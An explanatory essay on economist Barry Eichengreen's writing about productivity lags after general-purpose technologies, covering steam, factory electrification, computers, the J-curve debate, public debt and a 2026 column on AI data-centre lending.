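# Barry Eichengreen on AI and past general-purpose technologies: steam, electricity and computers

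## What Eichengreen has said about AI and the delay before productivity rises

Barry Eichengreen is an economic historian at the University of California, Berkeley, and, according to his Social Europe profile, a former senior policy adviser at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). He writes mostly about money, exchange rates and debt, but since the slump that followed the 2008 financial crisis he has also written several times about how long a new technology takes to make an economy more productive.

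Eichengreen has said little about AI. Only one of his texts, *After the AI Bubble Bursts* (2026), is entirely about AI, and it deals with the loans behind data centres. Elsewhere he mentions AI in a list, in a single sentence, or through examples in a column about jobs. His other recent subjects have been currencies, including the yen and central-bank digital money in columns listed by The Business Times, and the dollar in an interview with Ma (2026), *Amid rising dollar risks, Plaza Accord-style unity not feasible*. His fullest framework for judging the delay before a new technology raises productivity comes from a 2015 article (not his newspaper column of December that year). There he considers how many activities can use an innovation and how much of the economy must reorganise before it brings benefits. The article predates generative AI (systems that produce text, images or computer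 code). Most of what follows is therefore about earlier technologies, and readers have to infer much of his view of AI's timing.

### Productivity and general-purpose technologies

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise because workers have more equipment, or because firms get more out of the same people and machines. Total factor productivity, or TFP, tries to isolate the second cause: it is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. Economists calculate its growth as a remainder:

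TFP growth = output growth − (labour's share of income × growth in hours) − (capital's share × growth in capital)

Suppose output grows by 3%, hours worked by 1% and the capital stock by 2%, and labour earns two-thirds of all income. Labour productivity then grows by 2%. TFP grows by about 1.7%, because the increase in capital per hour accounts for the other third of a percentage point. TFP is the usual summary measure of technical progress, but it is a rough one because it is calculated as a remainder and so includes measurement errors.

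A general-purpose technology is one that much of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI appears to have all three traits. They say the label matters because an ordinary innovation gives productivity a brief lift, while a general-purpose technology adds to productivity growth for many years.

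Those years may start late. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics, which economists now call the Solow paradox. American productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s, so both sides of the argument about AI now use the paradox. Fortune (2026) quotes researchers at the San Francisco Fed who think that, if the 1990s are a guide, an AI boom may already have begun and "will only become clear in retrospect". The time between a technology's introduction and a visible rise in economy-wide productivity growth, called the productivity lag, is the theme that connects Eichengreen's columns.

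### The columns before 2020

In *A Productivity Boom-in-Waiting?*, Eichengreen (2012) discussed the reasons to fear a lost decade in the United States after the financial crisis: scarce bank credit, indebted governments and unemployed workers losing their skills. (The year is that of a blog's repost, and the column may be older.) He noted that the 1930s had all of these problems too, yet American output grew by 8% a year from 1933 to 1937 and by more than 10% a year from 1938 to 1941. The country had less equipment and fewer buildings in 1941 than in 1929, and unemployment was still 14% in 1937. Since output grew much faster than capital or employment, productivity must have risen quickly. Eichengreen called it the fastest productivity growth of any decade in American history.

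He drew on the work of another economic historian, Alexander Field, to explain the cause. Firms with few orders used their spare time to reorganise. Factories that had run on one central power source installed small electric motors on the shop floor. Railways made better use of their rolling stock and crews, and more companies set up personnel departments and research laboratories. Eichengreen thought he saw hints of something similar at General Motors and the airlines, and he described new information technologies as "today's analog to small electric motors", though he did not mention AI. He did not treat the boom as assured, and he wanted easier credit for small, innovative firms, stronger tax incentives for research, and public investment of the kind that built the Hoover Dam.

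In December 2015, Eichengreen reported in *What's holding back global productivity growth?* that global total factor productivity growth had been essentially zero for three years running, compared with 1% a year in 1996–2006. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University explained the slowdown by arguing that the epochal inventions, from running water to the jet engine, had all been made. Eichengreen said this would strike many people as implausible, especially those who, like him, lived near Silicon Valley and could see rapid advances in robotics, AI, biotechnology and materials design.

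Eichengreen contrasted Gordon's view with one he called popular among economic historians, that a radical innovation at first lowers productivity. His example came from Paul David, the Stanford historian of electrification. Before electric motors, belts and pulleys connected each factory's machines to a central steam engine, which limited where the machines could stand. Once each machine had its own motor, the owner could arrange machines, workers and tasks in a better order. Rearranging them took time and disrupted the old way of working, so output per unit of input fell before it rose.

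The Harvard economist Lawrence Summers had objected to this story because firms that are building a new system while still running the old one should need more workers, but the employment of American men aged 25 to 54 was falling. Eichengreen replied that the objection holds only if developing and installing the new technology takes a lot of labour compared with the jobs it disrupts. He gave electronic medical records as an example of a technology that doesn't. Hospitals were adopting and then abandoning systems, often ones that could not exchange data with the clinic next door. Doctors, including his wife, were seeing fewer patients because they spent their hours typing. The developers were few compared with the doctors they slowed down, and may even have been fewer than the doctors who had quit in frustration.

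The reply answers Summers, but if productivity can slump while employment either rises or falls, employment figures no longer help distinguish a technology whose gains are still to come from one whose gains have run out. Gordon and David would both expect the weak productivity figures of 2015. Eichengreen called such a slump a "harbinger of better times", but the column gives no test for recognising one before the better times arrive.

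In *Two Myths About Automation*, which Project Syndicate published in December 2017 and Social Europe reprinted the following month, Eichengreen disputed two claims about jobs. The first was that technology was destroying jobs at an accelerating rate. He replied that TFP had stagnated since 2005 in the United States and across the advanced economies, and that the combined rate at which some occupations added jobs and others lost them had been slowing since the 1980s. The second was that doctors, lawyers and other skilled workers, once safe, were now in danger. He granted that AI could read x-rays and that machines already searched for legal precedents more efficiently than junior lawyers, but argued that a client in a messy divorce still needs someone who knows her to advise whether to negotiate or sue. He concluded that technology would transform these jobs more than it threatened them.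 He expected no movement of workers on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, since most Americans already worked in services.

Eichengreen said workers would need continual retraining. German firms provide it, he argued, partly because workers have seats on company boards and partly because unions and employers' associations run training schemes together. American firms face no such pressure. He therefore proposed tax credits for companies that pay for their employees' lifelong learning, instead of the tax break for buying equipment that was then under discussion.

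This column is in some tension with the one before it. In the 2015 column, a low TFP figure was compatible with radical technologies that had yet to pay off. In 2017 he called TFP "the best summary measure of the pace of technical change" and used its stagnation to show that the pace was not quickening. TFP cannot be a timely measure of technical change if it also trails that change by many years. The two columns are consistent if the 2017 claim covers only technology that firms were already using, which is what matters for jobs at the time. But on that reading, flat TFP in 2017 was not evidence about what AI would do later.

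### The 2021 column

Eichengreen has come closest to addressing AI and delay in a May 2021 column, *Will the productivity revolution be postponed?*, published a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. He noted that American total factor productivity (TFP) had grown by 0.5% a year in the five years before COVID-19. If that rate rose to 2%, GDP growth would double from the 1.5% that the IMF was forecasting for 2023–26, and incomes would double in one generation instead of two. TFP had grown at almost exactly 2% a year between 1996 and 2004, when wholesalers, retailers and banks adopted digital methods.

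Optimists thought that the pandemic might revive productivity growth through remote work, online shopping, telehealth and automation in places like meatpacking plants. Eichengreen was less sure. Large firms were doing most of the digital investing and small firms were falling behind, which would weaken competition and give the leaders less reason to innovate. He also noted that some businesses had become less productive, such as restaurants that were paying the same rent to serve fewer meals.

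Eichengreen's "most fundamental" grounds for optimism were scientific: RNA vaccines, metamaterials, human genomics, nanotechnologies and AI. His most fundamental ground for pessimism was that these same advances "will most likely take years to show up in the productivity statistics". This is the basis for saying that he expects a lag for AI, but he lists AI as one of five advances and does not discuss how it differs from a vaccine or a new material.

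His evidence was the aftermath of an earlier pandemic, the influenza of 1918–20, which also followed a run of inventions. Engineers had improved the internal combustion engine and Henry Ford had developed the assembly line. A new type of receiver let the Radio Corporation of America sell sets that picked up distant stations, and wartime chemistry had made fertiliser cheaper. Productivity growth quickened somewhat in the 1920s, but on Eichengreen's account the full effect came only in the 1930s. Firms used the idle time of the Depression to reorganise, as he had written in the earlier column, and those least able to do so failed. Government built roads that let the young trucking industry cut the cost of moving goods. It took "more than a decade" for innovations of the 1910s to show up in the productivity figures.

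Project Syndicate's summary above the column has a stronger phrase than Eichengreen's "more than a decade". It reads that history suggests any acceleration will come late, "perhaps by decades". Those words are not in Eichengreen's text, and an editor may well have written them. The two phrases are closer than they look, because the time from the 1910s to the 1930s is anything from eleven years to nearly thirty, depending on the invention and on when its effect is judged to have become visible. "More than a decade" is the bottom of that range. Neither phrase is a forecast for AI, because the column gives no date from which to count AI's delay.

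The history in the column also makes it hard to treat the lag as fixed. A depression and a road-building programme helped end the delay, and neither had much to do with the inventions themselves. With a milder slump or slower road-building, the wait might have been longer.

Because some lag is likely, Eichengreen advises budget offices and central banks to plan for one and not count on the extra output before it exists. Governments can also shorten the lag. In the 1930s that meant building roads and bridges for trucks, and in 2021 it meant extending broadband so that the gains from digital technology would reach the whole economy, not just firms and places already well connected. Trucks could do little for distribution without roads, just as telehealth can do little for a patient without an internet connection. He did not discuss whether a lack of broadband was delaying the gains from AI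 in particular.

His last recommendation was to use taxes to pay for the $4.1 trillion of additional spending that President Biden was proposing. The economy was at most $1 trillion smaller than it would have been without the pandemic, and Eichengreen argued that only faster productivity growth could make up the difference. The spending would raise demand immediately, but the output to meet it might take years to arrive, and in the meantime the economy could overheat and prices could rise. He did not want to cut the programmes, because less infrastructure would hurt productivity soon and less early-childhood education would hurt it later. He thought people should insist on tax funding more firmly the longer they expected the delay to be.

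### Debt and the cost of waiting

After generative AI arrived, Eichengreen applied the same caution to the national debt in *Deficits and Debt in the Lens of History*, an undated paper for the Peterson Foundation. The paper takes account of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the American tax and spending law of 2025. Federal debt held by the public was then about 100% of GDP. After the law passed, the Congressional Budget Office's forecast for the end of 2034 rose from 117% to 124%.

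Eichengreen gives generative AI one sentence, writing that some independent analysts think it will significantly boost productivity and GDP. He neither endorses nor disputes their view. He then cites the Budget Office's projection of 1.8% growth a year for 2027–34 and observes that few people other than the most optimistic forecasters expect a spurt like that of 1946–73 or 1995–2000.

His reasons for not relying on growth are mostly historical. A debt ratio falls when the economy grows faster than the real interest rate on the debt, or when the government runs a primary surplus, meaning a surplus before interest payments. Between 1947 and 1973 the real short-term interest rate was about −1% and growth about 4%, and he and his co-authors estimate that this five-point gap explains two-thirds of the fall in the ratio. In the 1990s digital technology was lifting productivity and the economy grew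 by 3.8% a year, but the real interest rate on the debt was higher, at 4.5%. The ratio fell mainly because of primary surpluses, which averaged 3.7% of GDP in 1998–2001. Faster growth presumably helped to produce those surpluses by raising tax receipts, but they also owed much to deep cuts in defence spending after the Cold War, which Eichengreen sees no prospect of repeating.

For the present he uses round numbers: a 4% yield on ten-year government bonds, 2% inflation and 2% growth. The standard approximation is:

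Change in debt ratio ≈ (interest rate − inflation − growth) × debt ratio − primary surplus

With his figures the bracket is 4 − 2 − 2 = 0, so growth and interest cancel out. The ratio would then hold steady if the budget balanced before interest, but the budget is in deficit even before interest, so the ratio rises. He rules out the other options and is left with higher taxes. American governments at all levels collected 25.2% of GDP in taxes in 2023, against an average of 33.9% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

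One can extend his arithmetic to estimate roughly how a productivity lag would affect the debt ratio, though this illustration is not Eichengreen's. Suppose AI raises growth from 2% to 3% and nothing else changes. The bracket becomes −1%, and a debt ratio of 100% falls by about one point a year. If the extra growth arrives ten years late, the government misses out on about ten points of debt reduction, or a little over nine with exact compounding. By comparison, the 2025 law added seven points to the Budget Office's projection for 2034.

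The illustration's weakness is its assumption that nothing else changes. If the yield rose from 4% to 5% along with growth, the bracket would return to zero and the gain would vanish. This could happen, since Eichengreen's 2026 column names data-centre construction as a major contributor to the rise in American interest rates, because the builders compete for credit with a government that is borrowing heavily. An AI boom could therefore raise the cost of the debt well before it raises growth.

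### The 2026 column on AI and private credit

That column is Eichengreen's most recent and most direct text on AI. The Mexican newspaper Vanguardia carried a Spanish version, *Tras el estallido de la burbuja de la IA*, on 11 September 2026, and Social Europe reprinted the English one on 16 October. In it, Eichengreen asks what would happen to financial markets if the companies that build data centres and the AI firms that rent them earned less than investors expect.

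He gives two ways this could happen. AI's productivity benefits "could be overhyped", in which case firms would buy less of it. Or customers could turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, and run small versions on their own machines. In the second case, AI might be as useful as its promoters hope, but the owners of data centres would still lose money. A crash in AI investments would therefore be weak evidence about whether the technology raises productivity.

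A fall in share prices does not greatly worry Eichengreen. Consumption and investment would slow, and specialised funds would suffer, but he finds little evidence that banks and insurers hold much AI stock. Debt worries him more. Data centres cost more to build than their sponsors' spare cash can cover, so much of the money comes from private credit funds, which are non-bank lenders that negotiate loans privately. Pension funds, insurers and university endowments supply most of that credit. Banks also lend to the funds, taking the funds' loans as collateral. The funds increasingly bundle their loans and sell bonds backed by them in layers of differing risk, and too little information is public to show who holds the middle layer. Eichengreen compares this to the subprime-mortgage crisis of 2007–08.

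He draws no parallel with steam, electricity or the computer. He uses "could be overhyped" as a premise for a scenario about credit and gives no probability or date, so quoting it as his forecast for AI and productivity would be a mistake.

The delay he described in his earlier columns suggests a third way for the loans to go bad, although he does not mention it. AI's benefits might be real but late. He notes in passing that income from data-centre tenants is "still a distant prospect", while the borrowers owe interest now. By his account, the inventions of the 1910s could take until the 1930s to raise productivity and still count as successes. If AI took that long, a lender whose loan fell due in five years would have to write it off.

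## Eichengreen's two questions about any new technology

The two questions come from Eichengreen's *Secular Stagnation: The Long View* (2015), a five-page article he prepared for an economics conference that January. In it he considers four explanations for low real interest rates and slow growth. He discusses technology under one of them, the idea that firms had run short of inventions worth investing in.

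Eichengreen judges what a group of inventions will do for productivity by their range of applicability and range of adaptation. The range of applicability is the number of sectors or activities that can use them productively. The range of adaptation is how much of the economy has to reorganise before productivity rises. Roughly speaking, wider applicability means a larger gain, which takes longer to arrive if more adaptation is needed.

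### Steam, electricity and computers

Steam had a narrow range of uses. Citing the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, Eichengreen writes that for many years only textiles and railways used it productively, and they were a fairly small part of the economy. Electricity raised total output more because many manufacturing industries and households were using it within decades. He considers computers closer to steam. Their productive uses were in finance, wholesale and retail trade, and computer manufacturing.

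Steam also needed little adaptation, at least at first. Until the 1830s, its main users were textile mills and a few others, such as coal mines that had to pump out water. They could install engines without much change elsewhere, so productivity in textiles rose straight away. Electricity and the internal combustion engine required far more adaptation. Power companies had to build transmission lines and governments had to build roads. Businesses moved, cities changed shape, and factories reorganised production. Eichengreen notes that economists use these facts to explain why American productivity growth lagged from the 1890s to the 1920s.

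| Technology | Range of applicability | Range of adaptation | Effect on productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Narrow for many years | Small until the 1830s; not stated for railways | Immediate in textiles, limited overall |
| Electricity | Wide within decades | Large | Large, after a lag of about thirty years |
| Computers | Narrow | Not stated | Limited overall |

The table has only two complete rows, too few to support much of a general rule. They do fit the common-sense idea that the two ranges tend to grow together, since a technology that many sectors can use gives many of them something to reorganise. If so, the most important technologies are also the most likely to disappoint people early on.

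### Why growth may slow first

According to Eichengreen, firms and governments first spend heavily on adapting to a new technology, and they cannot get that money back if the effort fails. Meanwhile, the technology disrupts what he calls existing technological complementarities, which are machines, buildings, skills and routines that worked well together under the old technology. Output may grow more slowly for a while, even though people are working as hard as before. Once the reorganisation is complete, productivity growth picks up. In Eichengreen's account, a slowdown is more likely when a technology requires more adaptation, but even one that requires a lot may not cause a slowdown.

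In the working paper that preceded the article, Eichengreen cites Paul David on the reorganisation of factories and the macroeconomists Hornstein and Krusell (1996) on the short-run slowdown. Their paper, *Can Technology Improvements Cause Productivity Slowdowns?*, presents a model in which workers need time to learn how to use each new generation of equipment. When equipment starts to improve faster, firms move labour towards the newest machines, which workers understand least. Average know-how then falls, which lowers measured TFP growth.

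The slowdown in the model is fairly short. In one simulation, the yearly improvement in equipment rises from 3.2% to 4.1%, new plants start at 80% of their potential, and the remaining gap shrinks by 30% a year. TFP growth dips slightly, but output growth does not slow. A noticeable slowdown appears only if the new equipment fits badly with the old, so that new plants start at 60% of their potential, and then it lasts at most five years. Hornstein and Krusell add that the size of the effect depends on numbers economists know little about, such as how fast people learn.

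Five years is much shorter than the three decades Eichengreen has in mind for electricity. Learning to use new machines may explain a few bad years, but the rest of the delay presumably came from slower work, such as building power lines and replacing old factories.

An invented example shows how the two ranges interact. Suppose a narrow technology raises productivity by 50% in a tenth of the economy. If hours, capital and the relative size of each sector stay the same, total output ends up about 5% higher. A wide technology that does the same in 60% of the economy raises output by about 30%. But if the narrow technology takes five years to have its full effect and the wide one takes thirty, the narrow one adds about 1% a year and the wide one about 0.9%, so the annual figures would look nearly the same for the first five years.

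The work of adapting makes the comparison worse. Suppose that for the first ten years the sectors adopting the wide technology spend 5% of their work on reorganising, with no gain yet. By the end of the decade, total output is 3% lower than it would have been without the technology, and anyone judging it then would probably call it a failure. To reach the same 30% gain by year thirty, output then has to grow about 1.5 percentage points a year faster than normal for two decades.

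### Gordon's case that computers were simply weaker

Robert Gordon, whose work Eichengreen was answering, draws a gloomier conclusion from much the same history. Gordon's *Is US economic growth over?* (2012) describes three industrial revolutions: steam and railways; electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water; and computers and the internet. By his figures, the inventions of the electrical age kept American labour productivity growing at 2.3% a year for 81 years, from 1891 to 1972. Growth then dropped to 1.4% a year, even as computers spread. The computer boom raised it to 2.5% for eight years, from 1996 to 2004, before it fell back to 1.3%.

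Gordon argues that many of the great improvements could happen only once. Travel went from the speed of a horse to that of a jet, and no comparable jump has happened since. Computers eliminated a lot of tedious clerical work, but much of that happened in the 1970s and 1980s. The gadgets that came after 2000 were mostly for entertainment and communication. He asks audiences whether they would rather give up everything invented since 2002 or running water and indoor toilets, and reports that they laugh because the answer is so obvious.

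In *Secular Stagnation: A Supply-Side View* (2015), published alongside Eichengreen's article, Gordon accepts that good technologies can be slow to pay off. He agrees with David's explanation of why four decades passed between the first electric power station in 1882 and the spread of electric machinery in the early 1920s. But he argues that computers have already had their delayed boom, since offices and shops had finished reorganising by about 2005 and had barely changed their methods since.

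Eichengreen does not dispute Gordon's record of growth rates. His remarks on applicability even support Gordon, because they help explain the computer's modest effect. Only the range of adaptation gives reason to hope for faster growth. Eichengreen writes that some observers thought new technologies were disrupting health care, education, industrial research and finance, and that growth would accelerate once those sectors had adapted.

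### Telling a late technology from a weak one

The article has the same difficulty as Eichengreen's column of December 2015. Slow growth is consistent with both a major technology that an economy is still absorbing and a minor one. An earlier debate shows how long the uncertainty can last. In a comment printed with Hornstein and Krusell's paper, Gordon objected that if learning had been holding productivity back, growth should have rebounded to above its old rate. Instead, TFP growth in American private business had fallen from 1.9% a year in 1950–72 to 0.9% in 1972–79 and 0.2% in 1979–94. He suggested that the computer might just be a lesser invention. Productivity growth picked up that same year, so Gordon had been too quick to dismiss a delayed boom. But the boom was over by 2004 and was smaller than the one electricity brought. On Gordon's later figures, TFP growth during it averaged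 1.4%, still below the pre-1972 rate.

Applicability has a similar problem. Gordon notes that by 2000 every office had computers connected to the web. So when Eichengreen says that computers were applied productively in only a few sectors, he must be counting the sectors that gained from them rather than all those that used them. Nobody can make that count until the gains have arrived, because a hospital that is still struggling with new software looks much like one that software will never help.

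Eichengreen replies modestly that he is offering both ranges as "not a prediction" but a suggestion of what to look at. He attributes the hopeful reading of slow growth to others, although he came closer to adopting it in the December column. This is a fair defence, but it leaves others to find a measure of adaptation that does not depend on productivity.

Share prices are one possible sign of a coming boom. In another comment on Hornstein and Krusell, the economist Valerie Ramey argued that shareholders ought to notice a boom coming even when statisticians miss it. Real returns on American shares averaged −2.1% a year in 1973–79, so she doubted that a great technological advance was the main event of that decade. Ben Bernanke answered that two oil shocks and two serious recessions might have kept returns low despite better technology.

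More recent work uses the market value of firms to estimate how much they have invested in adapting. When a company pays staff to redesign its way of working, it builds something of lasting value, but national accounts usually record only the cost. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are investing and too high later, when they use what they have built but statisticians leave it out of the inputs. Economists call this dip and rise the productivity J-curve. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, estimate that American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level once adjusted for the hidden investment that accompanied computer hardware and software.

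Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, apply the method to listed firms in five countries for 2006–2020. They estimate how much a firm's market value rises with each extra dollar of software, research or organisational capital it owns. If a dollar of software adds more than a dollar to the firm's value, they take the excess as a sign of unrecorded spending, for instance on training. By this measure, official figures understated TFP growth by up to 1.6 percentage points in the United States and by much less in France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom.

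This is close to what one needs to apply Eichengreen's framework. Productivity growth was slow across the advanced economies in the 2010s, but American firms seem to have been adapting much more than the others, which gives more reason to expect a later pick-up in the United States. But the measure is reliable only if share prices reflect what firms are worth, so a bubble would look like a surge of adaptation. Bounfour and colleagues also assume that a fixed share of overhead costs goes into reorganisation, rather than observing it. And a low reading can mean either that a technology needs little adaptation, as steam once did, or that firms have not yet begun to adapt. Bounfour and colleagues favour the second explanation for Europe and Japan, where they think firms were reluctant to reorganise.

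### Applying the two questions to AI

The promising inventions Eichengreen lists in the article are robotics, quantum computers, graphene and genetic modification. The working paper adds the Internet of Things. He attributes the high hopes for these inventions to "optimists". AI is on neither list, so applying his questions to it extends his framework, and the answers below are not his.

AI's range of applicability looks wide. Chad Syverson, one of the economists behind the J-curve, writes in a paper for the Economic Innovation Group (2026) that AI is plausibly the newest general-purpose technology, after others such as electricity and the computer. Gordon (2018), in *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?*, called the impact of robots and AI evolutionary and thought they were replacing workers slowly, in a minority of industries. He wrote that before generative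 AI, so it is weak evidence about today's systems. A better reason for caution is that nearly every sector bought computers but, by Eichengreen's count, only a few gained much, and the same could happen with AI.

The range of adaptation is harder to judge. Syverson expects it to be considerable, because firms have to train workers, restructure and design new ways of working to benefit from AI. But most firms that want to use AI already have computers and an internet connection, whereas a factory in 1890 usually had to wait for a power line. Data centres and their electricity supply still need building, but the firms using AI do not have to build them. AI's delay may therefore depend more on how quickly organisations change than on construction, and the thirty years that electricity took may be a poor guide.

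Syverson warns that slow measured growth would not prove that AI is weak, even if most firms had adopted it. He and his co-authors found that official figures could understate productivity growth from earlier technologies for well over a decade. He thinks it is too early to say with much precision where AI is on the J-curve. His co-author Erik Brynjolfsson is more confident. According to The Decoder, he argues that the United States is already moving from investment into a "harvest phase". Since they developed the same model, they probably disagree about how to interpret the current data.

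## What the history of steam, electricity and computers shows

Eichengreen's view that an economy must reorganise before a major technology raises productivity rests largely on the history of American factories between the 1880s and the 1920s. Paul David applied this history to computers in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is an electricity generator), and later developed the argument with his Stanford colleague Gavin Wright. David wanted to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity, and his answer had more to do with factory layout than with electric motors.

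### From shafts to motors

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes a typical steam-age factory. A single steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts overhead turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If the engine or a main shaft broke, work stopped in a whole room or the entire factory. Turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

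The first large electric motors changed little of this. Owners replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. Electricity let the mill use power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor stayed as it was.

In the 1890s some manufacturers moved to group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. They could shut down one department while another kept running, and they typically burned 20–25% less coal. But fuel for power made up only about 0.5–3% of production costs, so the saving came to less than 1% of the total. Devine thinks the side benefits mattered at least as much. Related machines could share a workshop, and fire could no longer spread through the holes in walls and floors that belts had needed.

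Unit drive, with a separate motor on each machine, did away with the shafts. Owners could place machines in the order of the work, so materials travelled less, and overhead cranes could run anywhere in the plant. A single storey was enough, and buildings could be lighter because the roof no longer had to hold up the shafts. Workers could move or repair one machine without stopping the others.

In 1901 Professor F. B. Crocker of Columbia University summarised manufacturers' reports on electric drive. Output often rose by 20–30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These manufacturers had chosen to convert, so their results were probably better than average, but even half that gain would have been far larger than the saving on coal.

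### Why the gains took forty years

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882. By Devine's figures, electric motors provided less than 5% of factories' capacity to drive machinery in 1899 and 25% in 1909. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, put the share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by 0.2% a year in 1909–19 and 5.3% a year in 1919–29. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

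David and Wright's main explanation for the delay is that the old factories still worked. Their owners had already paid for the buildings, engines and shafts. A new electric plant therefore had to earn back its whole cost, while an old one only had to cover its running costs. Many firms added motors to their existing equipment and settled for group drive. When conditions for investment were good in the 1920s, firms built new plants and could use unit drive from the start.

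Power was also expensive. Its real price fell substantially only after 1914–17, as utilities built large central stations and connected them over wider areas. Utilities had largely escaped regulation by town governments, which allowed them to raise money for regional networks. Until then, factories had generated most of their own electricity. Purchased electricity ran 36% of factories' electric motor capacity in 1909 and 57% in 1919, according to figures Atack and Bateman compiled for *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*.

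Changes in the labour market also contributed to the surge. Before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year emigrated to the United States, but the war and then new laws stopped them. After 1920, the hourly industrial wage, relative to the general price level, was 50–70% higher than it had been a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully and kept workers for longer. David and Wright think the new factories and these labour-market changes reinforced each other, since a plant with a fast, continuous flow of materials needs reliable staff.

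One of their estimates gives a rough idea of electricity's share by comparing how widely industries adopted unit drive with how much their TFP growth increased. According to Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, the result implies that unit drive added 2.4 percentage points a year to manufacturing TFP growth in the 1920s, about half of the five-point acceleration. The true figure could be lower because industries that adopted unit drive early may have differed in other ways.

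The wait also varied by country. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and its manufacturing productivity grew faster after 1929 than in the five years before. Japanese cotton spinners were using electric power by 1903, and by 1930 Japan's factories had switched to electricity more fully than America's. David and Wright attribute this speed to the advantage followers have in adopting a technology after others have made the mistakes.

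### A test in five countries

David and Wright found that manufacturing productivity accelerated in all three countries, though by very different amounts. TFP growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before the war to 1.9% in 1924–37. In Japan it rose from 2.2% to 4.3% in the 1920s, then fell back to 2.2% in the 1930s.

Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, are more sceptical. They assembled comparable figures on electricity use in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and tested whether its spread brought the productivity bonus that many models of general-purpose technologies predict. They found no general boost and judge that the theory has limited power to predict growth.

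This is awkward for Eichengreen, who cites their paper to support his point that electricity required widespread adaptation but does not mention the paper's negative result. David and Wright offer a partial answer. They see no compelling reason for one technology to have equally large effects everywhere, and they credit America's bigger surge partly to its experience with high wages and its many high-school graduates, who were easy to train. But this answer makes electricity a weaker guide to timing. If the gains depended on schools, wages and investment as well as motors, no one in 1910 could have used the spread of motors to predict when productivity would rise, or by how much.

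### The 1920s and the 1930s

Eichengreen's own dates for when the benefits arrived also differ. In his 2015 working paper, he writes that productivity growth lagged from the 1890s until the 1920s, when much of the adaptation was complete. In his 2021 column, he says the innovations of the 1910s had their full effect only in the 1930s.

The dates differ partly because the working paper and the column cover different inventions. Both include the internal combustion engine. The working paper also covers electricity, while the column instead covers the assembly line, radio and fertiliser.

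The earlier date fits factories better. By David and Wright's figures, total factor productivity growth in manufacturing fell from 5.3% a year in the 1920s to just under 2% in 1929–37. Ford's assembly line, one of the column's main examples, was running at full scale just before the First World War and spread quickly through other factories in the 1920s, a lag of about ten years rather than twenty.

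The case for the 1930s comes from Alexander Field, whose work Eichengreen used in his column on the Depression. In Eichengreen's retelling, many of the gains came outside manufacturing, in railways and road haulage. His dates for roads do conflict, since the working paper lists them among the adaptations mostly in place by the 1920s, but in the 2021 column the trucking industry still needed them in the 1930s.

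Factories had not finished changing by 1929 either. In the production indexes that Devine reproduces, manufacturers made 3% more in 1937 than in 1929, with 12% fewer hours of work and 15% less capital. This fits Field's picture of firms reorganising during the slump. Eichengreen also says that factories installed small motors in those years, and the power capacity of factory machinery grew two and a half times between 1929 and 1954. Unit drive, which gives every machine its own motor, would help to explain that growth because it needs five to seven times the capacity of one shared motor. But Devine's figures for the years in between are interpolated, so they cannot show how much of the growth came in the 1930s.

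Two overlapping lags therefore fit the evidence better than one. Electricity took about forty years to transform factories, and some of that work continued into the Depression. Trucks, which depended on roads rather than power stations, took perhaps twenty years to transform distribution.

### Steam

Nicholas Crafts has estimated how much steam added to British growth. For each period he adds up the gains from having more steam equipment and the gains from supplying steam power or rail transport more efficiently:

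Contribution = (equipment's share of income × growth in equipment per worker) + (share of output × TFP growth in supplying the service)

For railways in 1850–70, the formula gives 2.1% × 5.9 + 4.0% × 3.5, or about 0.26 percentage points a year. Stationary engines, which drove mills and pumps, added another 0.12 points. The table compares the totals for steam, from Crafts's *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003), with the figures for electricity and computers from the 2001 paper. The computer figures include software and communications equipment.

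| Technology | Period | Contribution to growth (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| Steam, Britain | 1800–30 | 0.02 |
| Steam, Britain | 1830–50 | 0.20 |
| Steam, Britain | 1850–70 | 0.38 |
| Steam, Britain | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
| Electricity, United States | 1919–29 alone | 0.98 |
| Computers, United States | 1974–90 | 0.69 |
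| Computers, United States | 1991–95 | 0.79 |
| Computers, United States | 1996–2000 | 1.86 |

The steam figures are for growth in output per worker and the others are for growth in total output, but this makes little difference to the comparison. The 2001 paper measures steam in the same way as the others and finds a contribution of 0.26 points in 1830–60.

Eichengreen is right that steam's early effect on the whole economy was small, but his claim that it raised productivity in textiles immediately is harder to support. Crafts does not measure textile mills' gains separately, but he reports the historian Nick von Tunzelmann's finding that inventors developed all the major textile advances of the eighteenth century for other sources of power. Von Tunzelmann thought that if steam did help the industry advance further, it did so mainly between 1847 and 1860. In Manchester, the cost of steam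 power barely fell between 1800 and the late 1830s. An early mill could install an engine without much upheaval, as Eichengreen says, but it did not necessarily gain much from it.

Steam also had the longest lag of the three technologies. Crafts puts its main effect about 80 years after James Watt patented his engine in 1769. In the journal version of the paper, Crafts (2004) puts the peak at about 100 years. The two figures presumably refer to the start and end of the same period, 1850–70.

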